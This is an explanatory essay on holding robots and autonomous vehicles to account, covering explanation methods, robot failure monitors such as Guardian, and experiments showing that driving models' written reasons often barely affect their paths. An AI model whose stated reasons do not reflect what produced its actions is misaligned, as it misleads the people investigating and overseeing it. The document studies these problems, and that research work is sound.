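# Explanations and human-machine interfaces as means of holding robots and autonomous systems to account

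## What does holding an autonomous machine to account require?

Autonomous systems, such as delivery robots, driverless cars and some weapons, are machines that sense their surroundings and choose actions without a person deciding each one. When one hurts someone, people want to know what happened, why, and who answers for it. Engineers and lawmakers have proposed several tools for finding out. An explanation is an account of why the system acted as it did, addressed to a particular person for a particular purpose. A human-machine interface consists of the displays, alerts, prompts and controls a person uses to monitor and direct the system. An event recorder stores what the system sensed, decided and did, for use after an incident.

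In a hypothetical case, a delivery robot is carrying medicines from a hospital pharmacy to a ward. It turns a corner by the lifts and hits a visitor who has just stepped back to let a bed pass. She falls and breaks her wrist. The robot stops, waits eleven seconds and drives on to the ward.

Autonomous robots already move among people in hospitals and elsewhere. Diligent Robotics (2026) says its hospital delivery robot, Moxi, works in crowded hallways in more than 25 US hospitals. *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services* describes a robot that takes infusions to wards at 2.0 metres per second, faster than most people walk. Outside hospitals, KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports on a lawsuit brought by Trudy Perez, who was 73 and working in a university parking garage in 2023. She alleges that a Starship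 Technologies robot crossed in front of her, reversed and knocked her down. According to the campus police report, the robot drove away and then reversed again.

The injured visitor, now a patient in the emergency department, wants to know why the robot did not stop for her and who will pay. Two more robots are due before five o'clock, so the nurse in charge of the ward urgently needs to decide whether to let them in. The hospital's managers ask whether something they control, such as the route or the cleaning of the sensors, caused the accident. The manufacturer's engineers are looking for the component that failed and for other robots that use the same part. A safety regulator asks whether the robot met the requirements under which it went into service, and whether the rest of the fleet may keep running. If the case reaches court, the court must decide who broke which duty and what they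 owe.

Different audiences need different answers. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), an article on a draft transparency standard, divides them into users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. The nurse needs a sentence or two immediately. A certifier may need source code and test data, and can spend months reviewing them.

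### Accountability, cause, blame and liability

Scholars use the word "accountability" loosely. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, cite a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations alone that found 113 distinct conceptions of it. Bovens gives a narrower definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about European government. He defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, his term for whoever calls the actor to account, such as a superior, regulator, court or parliament. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

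Under this definition, the robot's manufacturer does not account for the fall by issuing a press release, because the release is addressed to nobody in particular and nobody can question the manufacturer. Publishing the robot's complete log would be transparent, but Bovens does not consider it accountability, because no specific forum has to examine the log. Scholars dispute whether the definition should include sanctions. Bovens includes the possibility of sanctions because without it the actor is only volunteering information, but he also counts informal consequences such as a ruined reputation.

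A delivery robot cannot fully take the actor's role. It can supply data and perhaps answers, but it owns nothing, so it cannot be fined, and if it is taken out of service, the hospital or the manufacturer bears the loss. Holding the machine to account therefore mostly means holding to account the people and organisations that built, bought and deployed it, using the machine as a source of evidence.

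Cranefield and Oren, unusually, ask what software agents would need to give and demand accounts themselves. In their hypothetical earthquake rescue, a supply robot arrives hours late after meeting an obstacle missing from its map. The human operator asks why it did not request a new aerial survey. The robot replies that its rules allow this only when the map is at least a day old, and the map was two hours old. The operator lowers the threshold to one hour and orders more frequent mapping, which means postponing the drones' maintenance. Days later several drones stop working, and a supervisor finds that the operator never consulted a maintenance technician. The robot's answer identified a rule that someone could change, but people still made all the judgments, and the operator had to account for the remedy.

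Accountability is easily confused with causal responsibility, moral blame and legal liability. Causal responsibility concerns only what contributed to an outcome. The porter who pushed the bed past the lifts is one cause of the visitor's fall, but nobody would punish the porter for it. Cranefield and Oren borrow an example from Melvin Dubnick, a scholar of public administration: two people on a bus meet and later marry because a third passenger did not take the empty seat between them. Moral blame also depends on what a person knew, intended and was able to do. An engineer who ignored a failed braking test deserves blame even if the robot never hits anyone. Legal liability is a legal obligation to pay compensation or bear a penalty. It can fall on a company whose staff all acted reasonably, since some product laws make a manufacturer pay for a defect without proof of carelessness.

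The hospital may have to give the regulator an account of the accident even if it is later found neither to have caused the accident nor to be liable for it. Findings on cause, blame and liability depend on that account, and they can be hard to reach. Many firms may have contributed to one robot, which makes it difficult to separate each firm's share of responsibility (the "problem of many hands"). Some philosophers also argue that a machine that learns can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed, leaving a "responsibility gap".

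### From failure to consequence

*An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes Olsen's summary of what accountability involves: establishing facts, assigning causality and responsibility, applying standards to the conduct and the reasons given, and imposing sanctions for what was wrong. With a machine, someone must arrange for it to keep a record before any of this can happen.

| Step | In the hospital case | What helps |
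|---|---|---|
| Record | The robot stores sensor readings, speed, braking commands and its software version as it drives | An event recorder |
| Reconstruct | Investigators put the readings in order and compare them with corridor cameras and witnesses | The recorder's data, including what the interface showed staff and what they pressed |
| Identify the cause | Did the sensors miss the visitor, or did the robot detect her and fail to brake? | An explanation, provided it names what actually produced the movement |
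| Judge fault | Should the manufacturer have tested for people who step backwards? Should the hospital have chosen another route? | Mainly test reports, warnings and training records; an explanation points to the choices worth examining |
| Impose a remedy | Compensation, a fine, a software change, a lower speed limit near the lifts | An explanation specific enough to show what to change |

An interface is most useful before anyone is held to account, when it lets someone stop the robot in time. It also matters later, when a forum judges fault. If the ward's screen displayed a warning about a dirty sensor for an hour, the nurse has to account for how they responded, but if it displayed a green light, whoever designed the screen has to explain why.

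A recent accident in Estonia shows how untidy the sequence is in practice. At about six in the evening on 26 October 2026, a delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn against a red light. According to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026), a bus driver braked hard, standing passengers fell, and the city's transport company said up to nine people were injured. The company also said that the robot had left the scene, which may be an offence. According to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, the operator, Starship, replied that its telemetry, the data that the robot sends back, showed the robot at a safe spot beside the road for several minutes. Starship also said that night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle signals had led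 the robot to misread the light.

So the parties disagreed about where the robot went, and the record that might settle it came from Starship, the company under scrutiny. Starship also supplied the explanation of the red light, but that explanation is specific enough for an outsider to check by putting a robot in front of the same signals after dark. Starship rerouted its robots away from the junction while its own investigation was still running. Cranefield and Oren list four kinds of remedy: putting right the service that failed, sanctioning those responsible, compensating the injured, and guaranteeing that the failure will not recur. Rerouting is a modest attempt at the last of these. It needs only a plausible cause, whereas a fine or a damages award needs a finding about someone's conduct or legal duty.

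Scrutiny can also begin well before an accident. Before the robot enters service, a certifier asks whether it meets its specification and whether the specification suits a hospital. While it runs, a nurse or a remote operator has seconds to decide whether to intervene. After a failure, investigators have more time, but only the evidence the machine kept. These stages call for different explanations. The message "Obstacle ahead, waiting" is useful to a nurse but nearly useless to a court. A certifier wants to know how the robot would behave in situations that have not yet happened, such as somebody stepping backwards into its path. Bovens treats accountability as retrospective but adds that it also serves prevention, because actors who expect questions can prepare for them. For a robot maker, preparing includes deciding before any accident what the machine will store.

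### Transparency, explanation and interpretability

Engineers and regulators use the terms "transparency", "explanation" and "interpretability" in overlapping ways. Transparency is the extent to which information about a system's state, reasons and limits is available to those who need it. Winfield and colleagues add that the information must be honest, relevant to the causes of the behaviour, and in a form the recipient can use. An explanation is narrower, since it is a single account, for one person, of why the system acted as it did. Machine-learning researchers commonly call a system interpretable to the extent that a person can follow how its inner workings turn inputs into outputs.

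Suppose the hospital robot's log shows an object 1.2 metres ahead and a braking command issued half a second late. Publishing that log makes the robot more transparent. An explanation would be that it braked late because it mistook the visitor for part of the bed. If an engineer can trace the mistake to a particular rule or threshold, the robot is interpretable in that respect. A robot can have one of these properties without the others. For example, its software might produce a fluent explanation of the accident even though nobody, including its designers, can follow the computation that moved the wheels.

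Official definitions of transparency and explainability differ. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a voluntary framework from the US standards agency, links transparency to what happened in a system, explainability to how it reached a decision, and interpretability to why it did so and what the result means to the user. Winfield and colleagues treat explainability as the portion of transparency that non-experts can use. Members of their working group disagreed about whether a plain log is enough or whether people need an interpretation of it. An interpretation generated by the system itself is easier to read than the raw data but may introduce errors.

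### How the machines work and who must watch them

A machine's design affects how hard it is to find a cause. The traditional design is modular. In the hospital robot, a perception module would detect the visitor, a prediction module would predict her next step, a planning module would choose a path, and a control module would move the wheels to follow it. Each module passes its result to the next, so an investigator can look for where the error began. For example, the perception module may have detected the visitor correctly, but the prediction module may have predicted that she would stand still.

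The modular design also has drawbacks. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) notes that errors accumulate from module to module. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that engineers may tune perception to detection scores that have little bearing on good planning. End-to-end designs address these problems by training the whole chain together, in the simplest case as a single neural network that turns camera images into movements. But this leaves investigators without handovers between modules to examine. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) reports that it is often difficult to locate the source of an error or justify a decision in such systems.

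A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and text and outputs robot or vehicle movements. Many versions also write out their reasoning, and *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents the approach as a route to interpretable decisions. However, the written reasoning may not reflect what produced the movement, and some developers do without it. *AutoE2E* (2026), for example, describes a driving network with no language component and no random sampling when it runs. Without random sampling, the same input should yield the same output, which would help an investigator replay an accident.

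Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, observe that systems built on explicit rules are often more transparent and easier to verify, while learned ones usually scale better. Learning also makes investigation harder. Diligent Robotics says that Moxi's new learned model improves continually with experience from the whole fleet, so by the time an investigator arrives, the robot may no longer be running the software it used in the corridor.

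Accountability depends as much on who must supervise the machine as on how it is designed. For road vehicles, the engineering body SAE International defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. At level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but a person must supervise it throughout and be ready to act, so it counts as driver assistance however capable it seems. At level 3 the person may stop watching under certain conditions but must take over on request. At level 4 the vehicle needs no such person within the area and conditions it was designed for, and at level 5 it needs none anywhere. AutoE2E is meant for both level 4 robotaxis and what the industry informally calls "L2++", advanced assistance that still needs supervision. If a supervised car makes a wrong turn, a forum will ask what the driver saw and had time to do, but if a robotaxi makes the same turn, the forum has to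 start by questioning the company.

Delivery robots fall outside SAE's scale, but they raise the same issue. An attorney who spoke to KYMA about the Perez case said Arizona law requires a human operator to monitor such robots remotely. If so, the evidence includes what that operator's screen showed.

### Two claims about explanations

One of the main arguments for explanations is that they let people judge how reliable a machine is. Winfield and colleagues write that transparency "both builds and calibrates confidence" among users, but calibrating confidence can also mean lowering it. Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is in a given situation, so if a robot handles the corner by the lifts badly, users should trust it less there. The test is whether a nurse who receives explanations stops the robot when it is about to fail and leaves it alone when it is not. The main danger is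 overreliance, which means accepting a machine's action or advice when it is wrong. The same article cites an experiment in which explanation tools made people over-confident in a model.

Many people also assume that explanations let people assign responsibility. Winfield and colleagues hold that accountability is impossible without adequate transparency. That may well be right, but people who receive an explanation may still blame the wrong party. To find out whether they do, researchers have to vary the explanation of the same accident and compare whom people blame. In the hospital accident, "The visitor stepped backwards without warning" could be true and still draw attention away from a manufacturer that never tested for people who step backwards.

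## How does a robot work out an explanation of its own behaviour?

Suppose the hospital robot is taking medicines to the ward and stops in front of an open door. A nurse asks, "Why didn't you go through?" The doorway is 1.1 metres wide, and the robot needs 0.8 metres. But a smear on the lens of its depth camera, which measures distances, has caused its software to calculate a gap of only 0.7 metres, so the robot waits for staff to help.

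The complete answer is that the robot stopped because the measured gap was too narrow, and the measurement was wrong because the lens was dirty. The second part matters more to the nurse, who can wipe the lens.

Some methods take the reasons for a robot's action directly from the program that chose it. Others use a separate model to interpret logs or pictures afterwards. A separate model works with more kinds of robot, but it gives less assurance that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it names what actually produced the action.

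### Reading reasons from goals and beliefs

The most direct method needs software that represents the robot's reasons explicitly, as belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents do. Their "beliefs" are stored statements about the world, such as "the lift is out of order", their "desires" are goals, and their "intentions" are the plans they are carrying out. Programmers set out the options in a goal-plan tree, with the overall goal at the top, subgoals below it and actions at the bottom. Some goals require every step beneath them, while others offer a choice of options, each with a condition attached.

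The hospital robot's overall goal is to deliver the medicines. Once it has collected them, it can take the service lift if the lift works, or the main corridor if the corridor is open. At the ward door it can drive through if the gap is at least 0.8 metres, or it can wait for staff.

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, gives an algorithm that derives explanations from such a tree and from the trace, the recorded sequence of actions. To answer "Why did you wait?", it collects:

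- **Desires:** the goals that lie above the action in the tree.
- **Beliefs:** the conditions that made the action possible, and the conditions whose failure ruled out other options.
- **Valuings:** the agent's preferences over options that were available but that it did not take.

For the hospital robot, this produces six factors. Its goals were to deliver the medicines and to use the main corridor. The medicines were ready, the corridor was open, the lift was out of order, and the gap was too narrow, which was the only factor the nurse needed.

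People who ask "why" usually have an alternative in mind. A contrastive explanation answers the question "Why this action and not that one?", and Winikoff uses the alternative, called the foil, to decide which reasons to leave out. The algorithm finds the lowest point in the tree that lies above both the action and the foil, which is where the agent chose between them. It discards the goals and conditions above that point, since they would have applied either way. It also discards the preconditions of earlier actions, assuming that someone who asks about the waiting saw nothing odd in what came before. Driving through and waiting are both part of the same delivery along the same corridor, so the only reason the algorithm keeps for the nurse's question is that the gap was narrow.

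If the nurse names no alternative, the algorithm considers every valid foil, roughly any action the agent could have taken instead. It keeps any factor that belongs in the explanation for at least one of these foils. In Winikoff's example, an agent uses its staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The answer to "Why did you get your own card?" contains six factors, and adding "instead of a colleague's card" to the question reduces them to two. Across 1,000 randomly generated trees, full explanations kept growing with the size of the problem, but the median contrastive explanation stayed about the same length once the full one exceeded ten factors.

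Winikoff then tested whether people benefit from the shorter answers. Winikoff received 161 responses from adults recruited through Prolific, an online survey platform, and excluded 30 people who failed attention checks and 27 who answered questions about trust inconsistently, which left 104. Participants read six short scenarios, three about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. Winikoff randomly assigned them to see full explanations, contrastive explanations or none.

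Participants who read contrastive explanations trusted both machines more than those who read full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust was 3.5 against 3.0 for the pancake robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. The contrastive group was also more confident that the machine had acted correctly in two of the six scenarios, and reported understanding it better in one. However, several of these differences only just reached statistical significance, and the two groups rated the quality of their explanations about equally. Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who had read full explanations were less confident that the machine had acted correctly than people who had read none.

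All participants also compared the two kinds of explanation side by side. They preferred the contrastive version in two scenarios and the full version in two, with no clear preference in the others. The cases where they preferred the full version show how the filter can remove relevant facts. When the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, its contrastive explanation was "I did this because I have a spatula", because the foil was tossing the pancake. But somebody might instead wonder why the robot flipped it at that moment, and the filter had removed the fact that the first side was ready. Similarly, the drone's contrastive explanation for flying towards a charging station left out its low battery. Winikoff recommends letting users name the foil themselves.

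The machines in this study behaved sensibly, and the participants rated their own understanding. So we cannot tell from the results whether either kind of explanation would help people notice a machine behaving badly.

In the hospital, "the gap was under 0.8 metres" is a faithful explanation because the software used that condition to choose. It also gives the nurse, who can see that the doorway is wide, a good reason to suspect the sensors. But the algorithm cannot trace the error back to the smear, because the tree contains only the belief about the gap, not the image processing that produced it. The algorithm also cannot explain an end-to-end network, which has no tree.

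### Searching for a change that would have altered the action

Many robots use behaviour trees instead. A behaviour tree is also a hierarchy of tasks, but the software runs through it repeatedly, from left to right. Each run is called a "tick", and each task that runs returns success, failure or "still running". A sequence node works through its tasks in order and stops at the first one that does not succeed. A fallback node moves to its next task only when the previous one fails.

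At the ward door, the robot might use a fallback node with two branches. In the first, the robot checks the gap and then drives through. In the second, it calls for staff. If the gap check fails, the whole first branch fails, so the robot calls for staff.

Such a tree is readable to an engineer but probably not to a nurse. Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025), in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, note that a robot using an earlier method answered "Why are you doing this?" by naming a task higher up in the tree, and could not answer "Why didn't you do that?" Their method uses a causal model, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. Software builds most of the model from the tree, and engineers add which variables each task reads and changes and how the variables affect one another. The robot must also record every change in those variables and the result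 of every task.

The nurse's question takes the form why(A, B), where A is what happened (the robot called for staff) and B is the foil (it drove through). The software then searches for an answer:

1. It recovers the value of every variable at the moment of the decision.
2. It keeps only the variables that lie upstream of the decision in the graph.
3. It sets one of them to a different value, disconnects it from its own causes, and recalculates everything downstream.
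4. If the decision changes to B, it stores the original value as a reason and the new value as the counterfactual.
5. It repeats this for every value of every upstream variable. If no single change works, it tries pairs, then threes, up to a set limit.

In plain English, the robot's explanation to the nurse would be, "I called for staff because the measured gap was 0.7 metres. If it had been 0.8 metres or more, I would have driven through." If the robot also logs how dirty its lens is, and the graph has an arrow from the lens to the measured gap, the search can return the dirty lens as a second reason. The nurse could also ask why the gap measured 0.7 metres and trace the causes back through earlier ticks.

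The search looks for the smallest change, measured by the number of variables altered. It does not account for how likely a change is or whether anybody could bring it about. As a result, it can return more explanations than a busy nurse would want. For a simulated robot that runs memory exercises, it returned about ten on average and 37 at most. The search can also become slow. With N variables that can each take R other values, testing every combination of D variables takes (N choose D) × R^D trials.

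Love and colleagues tested the method by changing one variable at the start of a simulation, asking why the robot then behaved differently, and checking whether the explanations included that variable. The explanations included it in all 687 cases where the change affected a randomly generated tree, and in all 196 such cases for the memory-exercise robot. Explanations for that robot took about half a second on average.

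A correctly written program was almost bound to get the perfect score, because the search tries every single-variable change, including the reversal that would restore the original behaviour. The test is good evidence that the software works as intended, but it does not show that engineers can build an accurate causal model of a real robot. The method also assumes that a task with the same inputs always has the same result, which is often untrue when wheels slip or people step in the way.

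If the engineers leave out the arrow from the lens to the measured gap, the search will never identify the lens as a cause, and its output will not show that the arrow is missing. So the people who build the model, who may well work for the manufacturer, decide in advance which causes the robot's explanation can include.

In *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026) review methods of this kind using the "ladder of causation" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the science writer Dana Mackenzie. The bottom rung, association, covers questions such as whether the robot tends to stop when its camera readings are noisy. The middle rung, intervention, covers whether wiping the lens now would get it moving. The top rung, counterfactual, covers whether it would have gone through just now if the lens had been clean. Of nine systems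 in the review's main table, six reach only the middle rung, including an earlier explainer for behaviour trees. Investigators often need the top rung, because they want to know whether an accident would still have happened if somebody had acted differently. The search by Love and colleagues answers such questions, but only about the variables in its model.

The review also covers robots that use automated planners, which work out a sequence of actions from a description of the world. One method turns the contrastive question into a constraint, so the planner must produce a new plan that includes the foil. The person then compares the two plans to see what disadvantages the alternative would have had. However, the planner still relies on the same description of the world, including the wrong width for the doorway.

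A more ambitious proposal in the review could find causes missing from the robot's current picture of the world. The robot would run a simulator of its surroundings and compare the predictions with its sensor readings. At the ward door, a simulator with the building's floor plan would predict a gap of 1.1 metres, while the camera would measure 0.7 metres. The robot would then list possible causes, such as a trolley in the doorway, a half-closed door or a dirty lens. It would replay the last few seconds in the simulator with each cause and select the one whose simulated readings best matched the real ones. Marfil and colleagues illustrate the idea with an imagined robot that hits a pothole it had not detected. They acknowledge that many problems remain open, including how to translate between the numbers a simulator needs and the symbols a robot reasons with.

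### Turning logs into a failure report

A language model can explain the behaviour of robots that have neither a goal-plan tree nor a causal model. *REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) introduced an approach that later researchers have built on and used for comparison. The system first turns the robot's recordings into text. It identifies objects in the camera images, works out their condition and position ("the apple is inside the white bowl"), and labels sounds such as running water. It then keeps only the moments when something changed, and separately summarises the scene at the end of each subgoal.

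A language model, in this case GPT-4, then checks the summaries one subgoal at a time to judge whether the robot succeeded. At the first failure, the system gives the model the detailed history up to that point and prompts it for the cause. If the robot achieved every subgoal but the task still failed, the system prompts the model to identify what was wrong with the plan.

In one example, a simulated robot has to boil water. At 36 seconds the log contains the sound of something dropping, and from then on the gripper is empty. At 44 seconds the robot tries to put the pot on the stove. GPT-4 correctly traces the failure to the earlier drop.

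Liu and colleagues tested REFLECT on 100 simulated failures and 30 failures with a real robot arm in a toy kitchen. In simulation, human evaluators judged its explanations correct and informative for 88% of execution failures, where the robot carried out a step badly, and for 84% of planning failures. With the real arm, the figures were 69% and 79%. The simulated tests were easier because the system received perfect information about which objects were present. Without sound, the real-arm figure for execution failures fell from 69% to 50%. A language model planning how to recover from simulated execution failures succeeded 79% of the time with an explanation and 42% without one.

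These results are about explaining failures, which is not quite the same as explaining decisions. In the real-world tests, a person operated the arm by remote control to imitate a robot's mistakes, so REFLECT had no machine decision to explain and instead inferred what went wrong from what happened in the scene.

At the ward door, a REFLECT-style summary might contain "door (open)" and record that the robot stayed where it was. The language model could correctly report that the robot failed to pass through an open door. But the summary describes objects, positions and sounds, and would probably not include the figure of 0.7 metres. Any cause the model gave would then be a guess, and could sound plausible even if it was wrong. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their system is less effective for failures of low-level control, because the summaries lack the necessary detail.

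Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) found in *HEXAR* that dividing up the job worked better than giving a language model every available log. HEXAR gives each part of the robot its own explainer. They installed it on TIAGo, a mobile robot helping in a studio apartment. One language model explained the robot's plans, and another explained its navigation from filtered logs. The researchers adapted the behaviour-tree method described above to explain how the robot asked people for help. A fixed template explained its speech, and a tool that ranks the inputs to a decision explained its pizza recommendations.

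A selector selects the explainer that will respond to a question. If part of the robot has failed or the robot's plan is invalid, the selector chooses the explainer for that problem. Otherwise, a language model chooses one based on the question.

The team created 20 situations, such as an obstacle in the robot's path or a person refusing to help. They varied the robot's instructions and the user's question, which gave 180 explanations for each method. They compared HEXAR with a single language model that received all the same logs, and with a version of HEXAR that ran every explainer and combined the answers.

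| Method | Named the root cause | Included a false statement | Named the cause with nothing false | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEXAR | 97% | 7% | 93% | 1.73 seconds |
| One language model with all the logs | 73% | 28% | 66% | 7.86 seconds |
| All explainers combined | 92% | 32% | 67% | 10.05 seconds |

Irrelevant information seems to have caused many of the combined version's errors. In one test the robot could not move because it was plugged into its charger. HEXAR and the combined version both gave that reason, but the combined version added a false claim that the robot's plan had been wrong. HEXAR's selector chose the right explainer in 179 of 180 cases. In the remaining case, the planner had left out a trip to the living room. When HEXAR was asked why the robot had not gone there, the selector chose the navigation explainer, which replied that it did not have enough information.

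The score may be lower in a hospital, where unforeseen faults would be harder to explain. In the test, the researchers caused the failures themselves and had given the navigation explainer a long list of examples of what could go wrong. Three co-authors graded the explanations, but they worked independently, didn't know which method had produced each one, and rarely disagreed. All the language models were copies of Phi-4, a fairly small model that runs on consumer hardware, so a stronger model reading all the logs might narrow the gap.

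To answer the nurse, HEXAR would probably select the navigation explainer, which could find the 0.7-metre measurement in the logs and report that the gap appeared too narrow. To identify the smear, the robot would also need an explainer for the camera, and the camera would need to log some sign of a dirty lens.

### Using a second model to watch the robot

Another approach is to have a separate model judge from pictures whether the robot succeeded. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, to do this for robot arms. To check a plan, Guardian receives the task, the proposed steps and a picture of the starting scene. To check an action, it receives a description of the step and pictures from before and after. It writes out its reasoning, then a verdict of success or failure.

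Recordings of robot failures are scarce, so the team made their own from successful runs. In simulation, they altered the robot's movements so, for example, the gripper missed the object. With recordings of real robots, they either kept the pictures and changed the instruction so it no longer matched them, or replaced the final picture with the first so nothing seemed to have happened. This produced more than 36,000 training and test examples, including successes.

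Guardian judged 77% to 86% of actions correctly on three sets of real-world tests not used in its training. On the two sets that included plans, it judged 70% and 89% of the plans correctly. It matched or beat GPT-4o, a much more general model, on every measure.

In a breakdown covering four test sets, Guardian recognised 91% of successful actions but only 76% of failed ones. It caught 96% of cases in which nothing had changed, but only 61% of those in which the robot left the right object in the wrong place or condition. An accountability log that relied on Guardian to flag failures would therefore omit many of the subtler ones.

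Guardian helped robots recover from failures. When it detected a failure, the robot tried again, using Guardian's reasoning as a hint. In a real-world test in which people moved or swapped objects while the robot was putting food in a box, the robot succeeded 15 times out of 20 with Guardian and 4 without it. Writing out the reasoning increased the time for each check from 0.68 to 4.3 seconds. That is acceptable between the steps of a kitchen task but too slow to stop a robot that is about to hit someone.

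The team also had a person check 300 of Guardian's written reasoning traces. In every case, the verdict matched the conclusion of the reasoning. When the verdict was wrong, the first mistake was usually in the description of the pictures (68% to 93% of errors, depending on the test set) and not in the reasoning that followed. This could help engineers decide what to improve.

Pacaud and colleagues call the match between reasoning and verdict "faithfulness", and conclude that a trace is a faithful account of how Guardian reached its decision. But the check shows only that the text is consistent with the verdict, not that the reasoning produced it. Even if the reasoning did produce the verdict, the trace would explain Guardian's judgement of the robot, not why the robot chose its action.

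A version of Guardian for delivery robots could compare pictures from before and after the attempt to enter the ward. It would probably detect that the door was open and the robot had not moved, and report a failure. This would help a remote operator responsible for many robots. But because it would have only the pictures, it could not report that the robot had measured the gap as 0.7 metres.

### Writing a reason before moving

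Some vision-language-action models (VLAs) write a reason before each movement, as part of the same output. The text may include the task, the remaining steps, the current step and the positions of relevant objects. The movement is a set of numbers, or symbols that each stand for a small range of numbers. At the ward door, a model might write "Next step: enter the ward. The gap is too narrow. Wait for staff." and then output zero for both forward speed and turning speed.

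The network learns this format from examples of movements with reasons attached, and the reasons often come from another model. For instance, Pacaud and colleagues reused annotations from a project on robots that reason in words before acting. In that project, vision-language models had labelled the subtasks and objects in recordings of real robots.

The nurse would get an answer immediately, without a causal model or a separate explainer. But the text could give a narrow gap as the reason for stopping when the robot stopped because of something else in the image. Detecting this would require experiments in which the text or the image is changed to see whether the robot's movement changes too.

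## Is the reason a machine states the reason it acted?

Suppose a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model stops at a ward door and writes "The gap is too narrow." That sentence may have helped cause the stop, or the model may have added it because such sentences often accompany stopping in its training data. A nurse would read the same sentence either way, but an engineer who acted on it would fix the fault only in the first case.

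A plausible explanation convinces readers whether or not it gives the machine's actual reason for acting, so they can't tell if it is faithful just by reading it. Researchers have begun to test whether the explanations that driving models give are faithful, and their methods would also suit a delivery robot.

Most of the tests include Alpamayo R1 or Alpamayo 1.5, two open driving models from NVIDIA. Each takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a sentence such as "Slow down for the red light", and draws a path for the next 6.4 seconds. The component that draws the path receives both the sentence and information from the images, so it could ignore the sentence. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, surveyed 171 papers on reasoning in autonomous driving. They warn that text can look like reasoning even when a separate planner produced the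 action.

### Behavioural and mechanistic faithfulness

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish behavioural from mechanistic faithfulness in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* An observer can check behavioural faithfulness from the outputs by asking whether the reason fits the scene, whether its steps follow from one another, and whether the path carries out the stated manoeuvre. Mechanistic faithfulness depends on how the model computes the path. In the strict version, the scene may influence the path only through the reason. If a researcher overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car must turn right, and the images must have no other way to restore the original path.

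A model can pass even a perfect behavioural check without being mechanistically faithful, although any mechanistically faithful model would pass it. Similarly, a passenger who has no control over the car may correctly announce every turn just before the driver makes it.

### Editing the reason

To find out whether the words affect the steering, researchers change the words. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with four driving models at KAIST, a Korean university. For each scene, they:

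1. Let the model write its reason and draw its path.
2. Replaced the reason with an edited one, keeping the images, the car's recent motion and the random seed the same.
3. Let the model draw a new path, and measured the average distance between matching points on the two paths.
4. Repeated this with a harmless paraphrase of the original reason, and subtracted the movement that the paraphrase caused.

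They subtracted the paraphrase because a network may react to any change of wording, even one that leaves the meaning alone. If D is the average distance between two paths, the formula is:

Effect of edit = D(edited path, original path) − D(paraphrased path, original path)

Suppose the original path puts the car 5, 10 and 15 metres ahead after one, two and three seconds. A researcher changes the stated reason from "slow for the pedestrian" to "the crossing is clear", and the new path reaches 5.4, 11.2 and 17 metres, an average difference of 1.2 metres. A paraphrase of the original reason gives 4.9, 9.8 and 14.7 metres, an average difference of 0.2 metres. The effect of the changed meaning is therefore 1.2 − 0.2 = 1 metre.

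Manalu and colleagues judged whether such an effect was large by comparing it with how far the path moved when they blanked the model's cameras. If blanking the cameras moved the path by 4 metres, an effect of 1 metre would count as 25%. The table gives their average results on this scale. A negative number means the paraphrase moved the path more than the edit did.

| Edit | What it does | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
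|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | Removes the reason | 26% | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| Filler | Substitutes meaningless symbols of the same length | 17% | 8% | 1% | 3% |
| Swap | Inserts a decision from another scene | 4% | 1% | 2% | 14% |
| Mistake | Rewrites the decision, for example from left to right | 10% | −1% | 15% | 19% |
| Negate | Uses a template to deny the decision, for example "no need to stop" | 1% | 4% | 3% | 18% |

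Removing their text affected AutoVLA and ORION much more than changing its meaning did. AutoVLA showed the same pattern on a second set of scenes. Alpamayo R1 reacted strongly to only one of the three edits that changed the meaning, while Alpamayo 1.5 reacted to all three.

Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's stated reason changed its path no more than paraphrasing it did. So the model draws much the same path without a reason, though a wrong reason can change it. Investigators who show that a different reason would have changed the path have not shown that the original reason produced it.

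Manalu and colleagues conclude that the models' stated reasons are only weakly connected to their driving. But blanking the cameras is a demanding standard of comparison, since it removes almost all of the model's information about the road. The "mistake" edit still moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's path by an average of 2.1 metres, which could determine whether a car stops before a pedestrian crossing or on it.

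### Removing the object that the reason names

A stated reason can also be wrong about the scene. Manalu and colleagues used image-editing software to erase the object mentioned in each model's stated reason, along with the object's shadow and reflections, and then ran the model again. They erased 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. The missing objects no longer appeared in the new reasons, which is good evidence that the text depends on the images.

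The path did not always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would move right around a stopped truck. With the truck gone, it wrote that it would move left because of another vehicle, but the path barely changed. Manalu and colleagues describe such cases but do not report how common they were.

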